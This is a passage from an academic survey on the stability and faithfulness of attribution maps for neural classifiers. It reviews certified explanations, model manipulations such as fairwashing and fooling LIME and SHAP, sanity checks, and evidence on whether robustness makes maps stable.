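In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels for any attribution method. They certify a pixel as important if it is in the top group in clearly more than 75 percent of noisy copies of the image, and as unimportant if it is outside the group in clearly more than 75 percent. Otherwise they leave it uncertified. They tested 12 methods on up to five ImageNet networks, with 100 noisy copies per image. LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of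 the image, had the most certified pixels when attributions were computed at the input pixels. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost none.

The guarantees cover very small changes. Ghorbani and colleagues moved every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 levels, a change with a Euclidean length of about 12 when values run from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues certified lengths up to 0.03, enough to move about 58 of the photograph's 150,528 values by one level each. Anani and colleagues used a radius of 0.10, which on the same scale would cover about 650 such moves. However, Levine and colleagues found that their maps held up under much larger attacks than the certificate covers, so the true protection is probably better than the guarantee.

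| Remedy | Guarantee | Size of change covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (Dombrowski and colleagues) | A limit on how far the softened network's gradient can turn | Nearby images with equal output, but the constant is too large to be useful | One backward pass per map |
| Averaged 0-or-1 maps (Levine and colleagues) | At least a stated number of the top $K$ pixels stay there, with 95% confidence | Euclidean length 0.03 | 8,192 gradient maps per image |
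| Pixel certificates (Anani and colleagues) | Each certified pixel keeps its verdict, with 99.9% confidence | Euclidean length 0.10 | 100 maps per image |
| R2ET (Chen, Guo and colleagues) | None computed in practice; a formula gives a safe radius | Depends on the image and network | Two extra backward passes per training step |

Newer work relaxes the guarantee or applies it to something other than maps. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) smooths the map, samples inputs near the original and measures how much the map changes per unit of distance. It then applies a statistical correction to the largest of these rates to get an upper bound. This method needs no constant from the network, but the sampled inputs represent typical changes better than the worst change an attacker could find. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to circuits,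 the small sets of internal units or connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour.

A certified map can still be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed gradient maps at the network's last layer and enlarged them to fit the image, nearly every pixel was certified, because the maps were almost the same grid pattern each time. When the researchers joined four photographs into one picture, the certified pixels in these maps fell on the photograph of the class in question no more often than expected by chance.

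### Instability as a property of the network

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that each map correctly describes how the network responds at its own input, and that the two maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. In the example with $a$ and $b$, both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are exactly right. So in their view, the attacks don't show that the gradient method is broken, which could seem to undermine the case for repair.

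Supporters of smoothing can accept this and say the fault lies in the network. Their strongest claim is that instability is a measurable property of the network's geometry that people can reduce. Sarpong and Commey include one such measure, Lipschitz stability, among their axioms for attribution methods. A map is Lipschitz stable if there is a fixed number $L$ such that moving the input never changes the map by more than $L$ times the distance moved. They observe that raw gradients fail this axiom in practice. For the function that returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, no $L$ is large enough, because the map reverses across an arbitrarily small gap, but with softplus $L = \beta/2$ is enough.

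The claim that curvature causes the instability doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good map looks like, and it is testable. If it is true, anything that lowers curvature should make gradient maps steadier. Softplus, added noise and large learning rates are very different interventions, and each made the maps steadier in the experiments. The evidence is weaker for rankings, which also depend on the gaps between scores, and the claim does not cover attention maps.

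Protecting a network's predictions isn't enough to protect its explanation maps. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that in a single-layer network, the input change that most disturbs the map is also the one that most disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks these two changes can be perpendicular, so an attacker can alter the map greatly without changing the prediction.

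## The view that attribution maps need not reflect the network's decisions

The attacks in the previous section alter a map by changing the input. Researchers can instead change the network so that its maps change but its predictions stay the same. If two networks always make the same decisions but have different maps, something other than the decisions must shape the maps. Researchers can build such pairs in several ways, some of which also suggest a safer kind of map.

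### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same amount $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. For this reason, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) called the gradient of a single logit meaningless on its own.

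Suppose a network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its logits for two classes are $2a$ and $0$. The gradient map for the first class is $(2, 0)$, and only $a$ affects the probabilities. Adding $10b$ to both logits gives $2a + 10b$ and $10b$, and the map becomes $(2, 10)$. Feature $b$ now looks five times as important as $a$, yet it still has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting $2a$ from both original logits instead gives $0$ and $-2a$. The first class's map is then $(0, 0)$, although the prediction still depends on $a$.

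The map $(2, 10)$ is perfectly faithful to the logit, but treating the logit as the decision is a mistake, because the decision depends only on the differences between logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image network. They multiplied the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps that had located a football or a dog now highlighted the top left corner, whatever the picture showed. Further training would not repair the network, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term. Anyone who downloaded the network would also find the change hard to notice, because its outputs are identical to the original's.

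Computing maps from the probabilities or from the difference between two logits avoids this problem. In the example, the difference is $2a$ with or without the added $10b$, so its gradient stays at $(2, 0)$. Lerma and Lucas's heatmaps didn't change when they computed them from probabilities. The problem also doesn't affect the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted or the gap between the top two logits that Etmann and colleagues studied.

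Both remedies have drawbacks. A confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes. At $a = 5$, the first class has a probability of 0.99995, with a gradient of only about $(0.00009, 0)$. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate loss gradients when the network is this confident. Logit differences don't shrink in the same way, but with a thousand classes the user has to choose which rival class to compare against.

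Srinivas and Fleuret also found a way to alter loss gradients. Adding a very fine wave, $\epsilon \sin(ma)$, to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its gradient by $m\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $m$ is 10,000, the gradient can change by 10 while the loss changes by at most 0.001. Smoothing works well against this because averaging over even slight noise cancels the wave.

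### Logit gradients as a model of the data

Since training doesn't constrain what the logits have in common, the gradients of an ordinary network could show almost anything. In practice they often highlight the pictured object, if noisily. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret reinterpret the logits as a model of the data:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x, i)$ is the probability density of image $x$ occurring with label $i$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives back the softmax probabilities, so any classifier doubles as a model of what each class looks like. If all classes are equally common, then

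$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i)$$

In this reading, the logit gradient is the direction that makes the image more typical of class $i$. Adding $10b$ to both logits in the example means inputs with a large $b$ are more common in both classes, which doesn't help tell the classes apart.

Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when this implicit model is close to the true distribution of images. They tested it with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. To improve the implicit model, they used score matching, which adds a penalty on

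$$\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2 f_i(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the sum of the log density's second derivatives. Lowering this term makes the log density curve downwards at real images, while the second term keeps its slope small there, so real images end up near the peaks. To worsen the implicit model, the researchers trained another network to increase the first term. They then generated images from each network by repeatedly changing random inputs to raise a class's logit, and used a separate classifier to test whether the results were recognizable.

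| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Improved implicit model | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Worsened implicit model | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern, looking clearest for the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty and noisiest for the network with the worsened model. It is unclear why a simple gradient penalty produced more recognizable images than score matching, which is designed to model the data.

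Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps of all four networks to choose unimportant pixels for the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and penalized networks worked better than the ordinary network's own map. A map can therefore be useful for a network without describing that network in particular, perhaps because the background of a photograph matters little to any classifier.

This result complicates the view that robust networks have more interpretable maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has similar effects to score matching. If so, the clean maps of robust networks partly show what the classes look like, rather than how the network tells them apart. They advise avoiding logit gradients, or at least using them only with networks trained by score matching or with a gradient penalty.

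### Networks that agree on every realistic input

Comparing logits undoes the shift, but Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, found a freedom that also affects maps of probabilities and logit differences. They assume that the data manifold is a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions $d$ than the input has features $D$. Take any classifier whose slopes are bounded, and any target map $\phi^t$. They proved that another classifier gives exactly the same output for every input on the surface but has a gradient map $\phi$ with

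$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi^t_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

when the maps are scaled so that no score is larger than ½.

The network's outputs on the data manifold determine its gradient in only $d$ directions and leave the other $D - d$ free, just as the heights along a road determine how steep the road is but not how the ground slopes on either side. If photographs with 150,528 colour values formed a 1,000-dimensional surface, the error could be below 0.007.

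Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient map shows that gender dominates. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

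| Classifier | Gradient (gender, income, taxes) | Gradient projected onto the data manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ | $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ |
| Altered | $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ | $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ |

The altered classifier's gradient makes gender look negligible. The gradient is still correct as a rate of change, because raising an applicant's income without raising their taxes would change the score enormously, although no such applicant exists.

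The researchers also altered image networks so that their attribution maps showed the number 42. This changed accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by only about 0.2 percent. The maps showed 42 for test images too, and a single altered network gave misleading maps with the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

To remedy this, Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the data manifold, keeping only the part that runs along it. Any two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same projected gradient, as the last column of the table shows. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they estimated the manifold's directions at each image from its nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 training images were too sparse for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and altered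 networks looked alike, and training a network to manipulate the projected maps directly was much less effective. Anders and colleagues describe the method as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

Projection alone doesn't undo the logit shift, because the added function $g$ can also vary along the manifold. Projecting the gradient of a logit difference deals with both problems, because the network's probabilities on realistic inputs then completely determine the map. But the projected map leaves out how the network responds to unrealistic changes, which matters for studying adversarial attacks.

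### Networks altered to hide what they use

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already altered the maps of large ImageNet networks by retraining them with a penalty on the maps. In one version, Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the frame of the picture regardless of its content. By the researchers' threshold, this worked on 82 to 97 percent of 10,000 test images, depending on the network. Across all versions, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. They also swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures containing both, which worked well on the network VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121.

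Retraining might also have changed what the networks relied on, so Heo and colleagues ran a deletion test on one altered network. Deleting pixels in the order given by the original map affected the original and altered networks almost equally, while deleting them in the order given by the altered map had less effect than deleting them in a random order. So the altered network still seemed to rely on roughly the same parts of the picture.

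SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, by around 10 percentage points. Adversarial training offered less protection, since Heo and colleagues could alter the Grad-CAM heatmaps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while preserving its robustness. A robust network's gradients can vary less off the data manifold, but Grad-CAM uses gradients at an inner layer, where that limit doesn't directly apply.

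Methods that don't use gradients have a similar weakness. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP replaces features with typical values from the data and divides the change in output among the features using a rule from game theory. Many of these altered inputs don't look like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that used only race or gender on real data but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. They used datasets on reoffending (COMPAS), crime rates and credit.

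| Dataset | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first | Same decisions as the biased rule (LIME attack) | Same decisions as the biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the artificial inputs triggered a rule that used two harmless features. The attack then worked on only 67 percent of COMPAS cases and 71 percent of crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread SHAP's scores over several features when no single one stands out. The attack also depends on a detector that tells real inputs from artificial ones. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) passed 0.8. More realistic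 artificial inputs should therefore make both methods harder to fool. Later work on defences includes *SHLIME* (2025).

### Randomizing the weights and labels

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. Second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize the labels. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those of the properly trained network.

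| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original, but the outline of the object remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that neither method can help people debug a network, and noted that both produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

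Gradient times input gave a mixed result because multiplying an image by random numbers still leaves a noisy version of the image, especially if its background is zero. A person can therefore still recognize a bird in the map after the network can no longer recognize one. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 no longer appears in the map after the weights are randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports a rerun in which every method that left the gradient calculation unmodified responded to random weights.

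Critics accept that a map should depend on the network, but argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. Even a random network responds mostly to the digit, so the trained and random networks may have similar maps because both maps are correct. They designed tasks where the correct maps would differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the network had to identify either the digit or the shape. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks, and it highlighted the relevant object in the one with shapes. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from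 bad ones, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass their version.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the scoring also favours noisy maps. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, multiplies a comparison of average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero too. Low similarity counts as success, and a method that produced random dots would therefore pass almost perfectly.

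Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after randomization. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random, so the lake should get a low score in the maps from both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry signals past the randomized layer, and the logits before and after randomization were noticeably correlated. Guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the randomization test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, these two methods did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

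These criticisms mean that failing the test isn't enough to rule out a method. Grad-CAM passed, but Heo and colleagues could still make its heatmaps highlight the border of the image, so passing doesn't make a method trustworthy either.

### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks on the same MNIST images. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took those values with 1 subtracted from each, and the researchers adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the difference. The two networks had the same weights, and they produced the same outputs and gradients for every image.

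For the function $f = 3a - b$ from earlier, gradient times input at $(1, 2)$ gives $(3, -2)$. If we subtract 1 from each feature, the input becomes $(0, 1)$ and the equivalent function is $3a - b + 2$, which still gives 1. The gradient is still $(3, -1)$, but gradient times input is now $(0, -1)$. The score of feature $a$ has dropped from 3 to 0, although nothing about the decision has changed.

In the MNIST experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks, while gradient times input gave different maps. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros but the same map when the baseline was the darkest possible image, because that baseline shifts along with the data. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged. With a shift chosen to fit a particular image, Kindermans and colleagues made a hand-drawn cat appear in the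 explanation of a digit, even when Integrated Gradients used the dark baseline.

Integrated Gradients gives the two networks different scores because a baseline of zero means black in one and white in the other. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, the scores match. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data first would undo this kind of shift for many methods, but they doubt that it would work for every transformation.

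### Complete maps and local questions

People often infer from a positive score that raising a feature would raise the output. For methods like Integrated Gradients and SHAP, this inference can be wrong however small the change is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone.

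Consider two functions of a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both cases. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

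Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a user looks only at the scores and tries to decide between them, for instance between "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognizing the first kind of behaviour, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognizing the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

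Tossing a coin does equally well, scoring 0.5 on both. The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The second is that the family of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

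The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can always be used to answer questions about small enough changes, although it can fail for larger ones. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows that the network is simple, for example linear.

### What ordinary training produces

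Most of these results show that misleading networks exist, or that someone can build them, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers the worst network in a very large family, which a user may never encounter. Lerma and Lucas suggest that a logit shift might arise unintentionally, but give no example.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, then checked whether the feature's score predicted the direction of the change in output and whether the output would respond strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

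The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features were single pixels and few people want to know what one pixel does. Yona and Greenfeld's remaining experiment tested whole objects. They joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one particular group of classes. In the examples they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, and not the baboon. Ordinary maps can apparently identify the relevant object even if their individual pixels mean little.

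The difference may arise because, according to Anders and colleagues, ordinary training leaves the off-manifold part of the gradient essentially random. Projecting this part out also made the maps of unaltered networks less noisy. Random errors in individual pixels could largely cancel over a whole object.

A developer who trained the network can reasonably rely on this, but an auditor checking someone else's network can't, because the owner may have altered it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering specific questions by running the network on many changed inputs. For example, checking whether 10 watermark pixels affect an output takes about 20,000 runs, if the output can't change faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Some checks are much easier. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built for COMPAS hid their use of race from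 LIME completely, but counting their decisions by race would have exposed it.

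## Whether robustness, stability and faithfulness rise together

If robustness, stability and faithfulness rose together, a network that resists attack would have stable maps, and those maps would be faithful. Researchers have mostly studied these two links separately. A proof supports the link between robustness and stability, although experiments complicate it. Whether stable maps are faithful depends on the size of the input change whose effect they are supposed to predict.

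### From robust predictions to stable maps

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already gives stable explanations. They also proved that if a model isn't robust, combining it with a kernel, a rule for averaging the model over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more stable. SmoothGrad uses a kernel whose weights follow a bell curve. Tan and Tian tested the theory on six explanation methods and four types of network.

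For plain gradient maps, "robust" has to mean more than that the predicted class stays the same. Suppose a classifier has one feature and predicts a class according to the sign of

$$g(x) = 3x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

At $x = 1$ the score is about 3, and no change to $x$ smaller than about 1 flips the decision, so the prediction is very robust. But the gradient map is very unstable, because the tiny wave makes the gradient swing between $-7$ and 13 when $x$ changes by only 0.0003.

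Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, identified a limit on curvature that rules out such cases, the same limit that supporters of smoothing rely on. For a gradient map, though, this comes close to assuming that the map is stable, because curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes, and the gradient is the map. Adversarial training doesn't impose this limit directly.

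Smoothed maps need less. The SmoothGrad map is, in expectation,

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\, f(x + \epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The right-hand side contains only outputs, so the map is steady whenever the outputs are. If adding the same noise to $x$ and to a neighbour $x'$ always gives outputs within $c$ of each other, the maps at the two points differ by at most about $0.8c/\sigma$. In the example, moving $x$ by 0.0003 changes the output by at most 0.003. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the SmoothGrad score can therefore change by at most 0.024, while the plain gradient can change by 20. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* links explanations to outputs in a similar way, but its smoothness condition has to hold only with high probability.

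Experiments only partly agree with the theory. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarially trained networks had more stable maps on smaller datasets, but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones. Levine and colleagues had found almost no advantage even on handwritten digits.

### Different maps at equal robustness

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to change the stability of maps without changing the robustness of predictions. They measure stability with an attack that slightly alters one image so that its map resembles another image's map. They record the squared distance between the two maps before and after the attack, and count a larger remaining distance as better stability. For CIFAR-10, they formed 22,350 pairs from 150 images.

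They first trained a small convolutional network with TRADES and varied the weight on robustness. They computed the maps by multiplying the gradient by the input. Distances are in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Weight on robustness | Accuracy under attack (%) | Distance before | Distance after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 31.8 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 63% |
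| 10 | 34.9 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 62% |

The remaining distance nearly doubles, but this is weaker support than it appears for the view that robust networks have stable maps, because the maps also start further apart and the share of the distance that remains after the attack barely changes. Two maps lie further apart if their scores are larger or if each map concentrates on a few pixels. Adversarial training tends to concentrate maps, as Lunk and colleagues explained, so part of the increase may be unrelated to resistance to the attack.

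Chen, Huang and colleagues also report distances for the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on five datasets. Dividing the distance after the attack by the distance before gives these shares:

| Dataset | Small network, ordinary | Small network, adversarial | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68% | 71% | 54% | 71% |
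| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 41% | 44% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 66% | 39% | 68% |
| TinyImageNet | 66% | 71% | 47% | 75% |

By this measure, adversarial training made maps harder to redirect in nine of the ten comparisons, and by 17 to 30 percentage points on the larger network. The exception was on the small network for CIFAR-10, where the share for plain gradient maps still rose from 58 to 63 percent. (The small network's Fashion-MNIST results deserve little weight, because the adversarially trained version was 74 percent accurate under attack but only 63 percent without one, and an effective attack can't raise accuracy.) These data therefore support a link between robust predictions and stable maps more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

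A link is not the same as a guarantee, and the paper's main experiment tests the guarantee. The researchers added a term to adversarial training that depends on how much random noise $\zeta$ changes the map $I$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, \|I(x + \zeta) - I(x)\|_2^2$$

A positive $\lambda$ penalizes changes in the map and a negative $\lambda$ rewards them. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of the small network were almost equally accurate under attack, at 35.25 and 34.86 percent. But the distance remaining after an attack on the map was 1.3 with the penalty and 7.6 with the reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues concluded that robust predictions and robust maps aren't inherently linked.

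The network trained to keep its maps steady scores as the less stable one because of how this measure works. If a network had the same map for every image, the distance between its maps would start at 0 and stay there. That is the worst possible result by this measure, although the same maps would be perfectly stable by max-sensitivity. The penalty pushed maps toward this sameness, since they began only 3.6 apart, compared with 19.0 with the reward. The shares that survived the attack were close, at 36 and 40 percent.

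On the ResNet-18, however, 67 percent of the distance remained with the penalty and 52 percent with the reward, although accuracy under attack was again nearly equal (29.7 and 29.3 percent). So two networks can be about equally robust while their maps differ in stability by either measure, but the two measures rank the networks in opposite order.

### Steady relative to the input or the output

Bhusal and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures when they compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with their added blur. For each dataset, they used 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

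Input-side stability measures how similar an image's map is to the map of a noisy copy with the same predicted class. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and a lower score is better. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. The table covers plain gradient maps.

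| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and, on all three datasets, more stable under input noise. However, it made them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Integrated Gradients followed the same pattern, with its instability relative to the output rising from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST.

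These results are consistent because the output-side score is a ratio, the change in the map divided by the change in the logits. Suppose a small change to the image used to change the map by 10 units and the logits by 2, a ratio of 5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6 and 1, the map is steadier but the ratio rises to 6. Adversarial training is meant to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the image, so the ratio gets worse unless the change in the map shrinks by at least the same proportion. Which measure matters depends on the user. A doctor comparing two nearly identical scans cares about the change in the map itself, while someone who wants the explanation to change only when the network's output changes cares about the ratio.

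The blur made the maps even steadier under input noise, but for gradient maps it only partly reversed the rise in output-side instability. Other filters sometimes did better. A median filter lowered the Fashion-MNIST score for gradient maps to 10.01, but it raised the score for Integrated Gradients to 11.94, far worse than with adversarial training alone. The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robust networks, because the adversarially trained network was only 12 percent accurate under attack.

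Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing which network a map came from.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
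| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the most comprehensible of the three | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants often described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and the adversarially trained network's maps as sharp but incomplete. The ratings measure plausibility, and on these two datasets people trusted the ordinary network's maps least, even though those maps were the most stable relative to the output.

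Faithfulness changed less than the ratings did. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with ROAD, a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and tracks how quickly accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.20 with ordinary training to 0.23 with adversarial training and 0.24 with the blur. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 and 0.28 across the same three conditions. By this test, the blur usually preserved faithfulness, but not always.

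### Stable maps and faithful maps

A constant map, which is the same for every input, is perfectly stable but useless, so stability isn't enough for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues point out a less extreme risk, that a very stable map can highlight a misleading region. Such a map could still be faithful if the network relies on that region.

The harder question is whether making an informative map steadier brings it closer to what the network computes. The function $f(x) = |x|$ is a simple test. A ReLU network can compute it exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At $x = 0.01$ the gradient is 1, and at $x = -0.01$ it is $-1$, so the map reverses over a distance of 0.02. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the SmoothGrad score is

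$$\phi(x) = 2\,\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma = 1$, the score at 0.01 is only 0.008, because nearly half the noisy copies fall on the other side of zero and their gradients of $-1$ cancel the gradients of 1.

The table compares these scores for small and large changes. Raising $x$ from 0.01 to 0.015 raises the output by 0.005, and the third column shows how much of that increase each score predicts. The last column is the infidelity for random changes with a standard deviation of 1.

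| Noise $\sigma$ | Scores at 0.01 and −0.01 | Share of the small increase predicted | Infidelity for large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and −1 | 100% | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 and −0.68 | 68% | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 and −0.08 | 8% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.008 and −0.008 | 0.8% | 0.98 |

More noise makes the map steadier, but it also makes it badly wrong for small changes, since a score of 0.008 suggests that $x$ hardly matters. For large changes, the same score has the lowest possible infidelity, because the graph of $|x|$ is a V and the best straight line near the bottom of a V is almost flat.

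The best score, 0.008, is still not a good one, because a score of exactly 0, which would mean that $x$ has no effect, also has an infidelity of 0.98. Moving $x$ by 1 in either direction raises the output by about 1, and no single number can express a rise in both directions.

### When smoothing improves both

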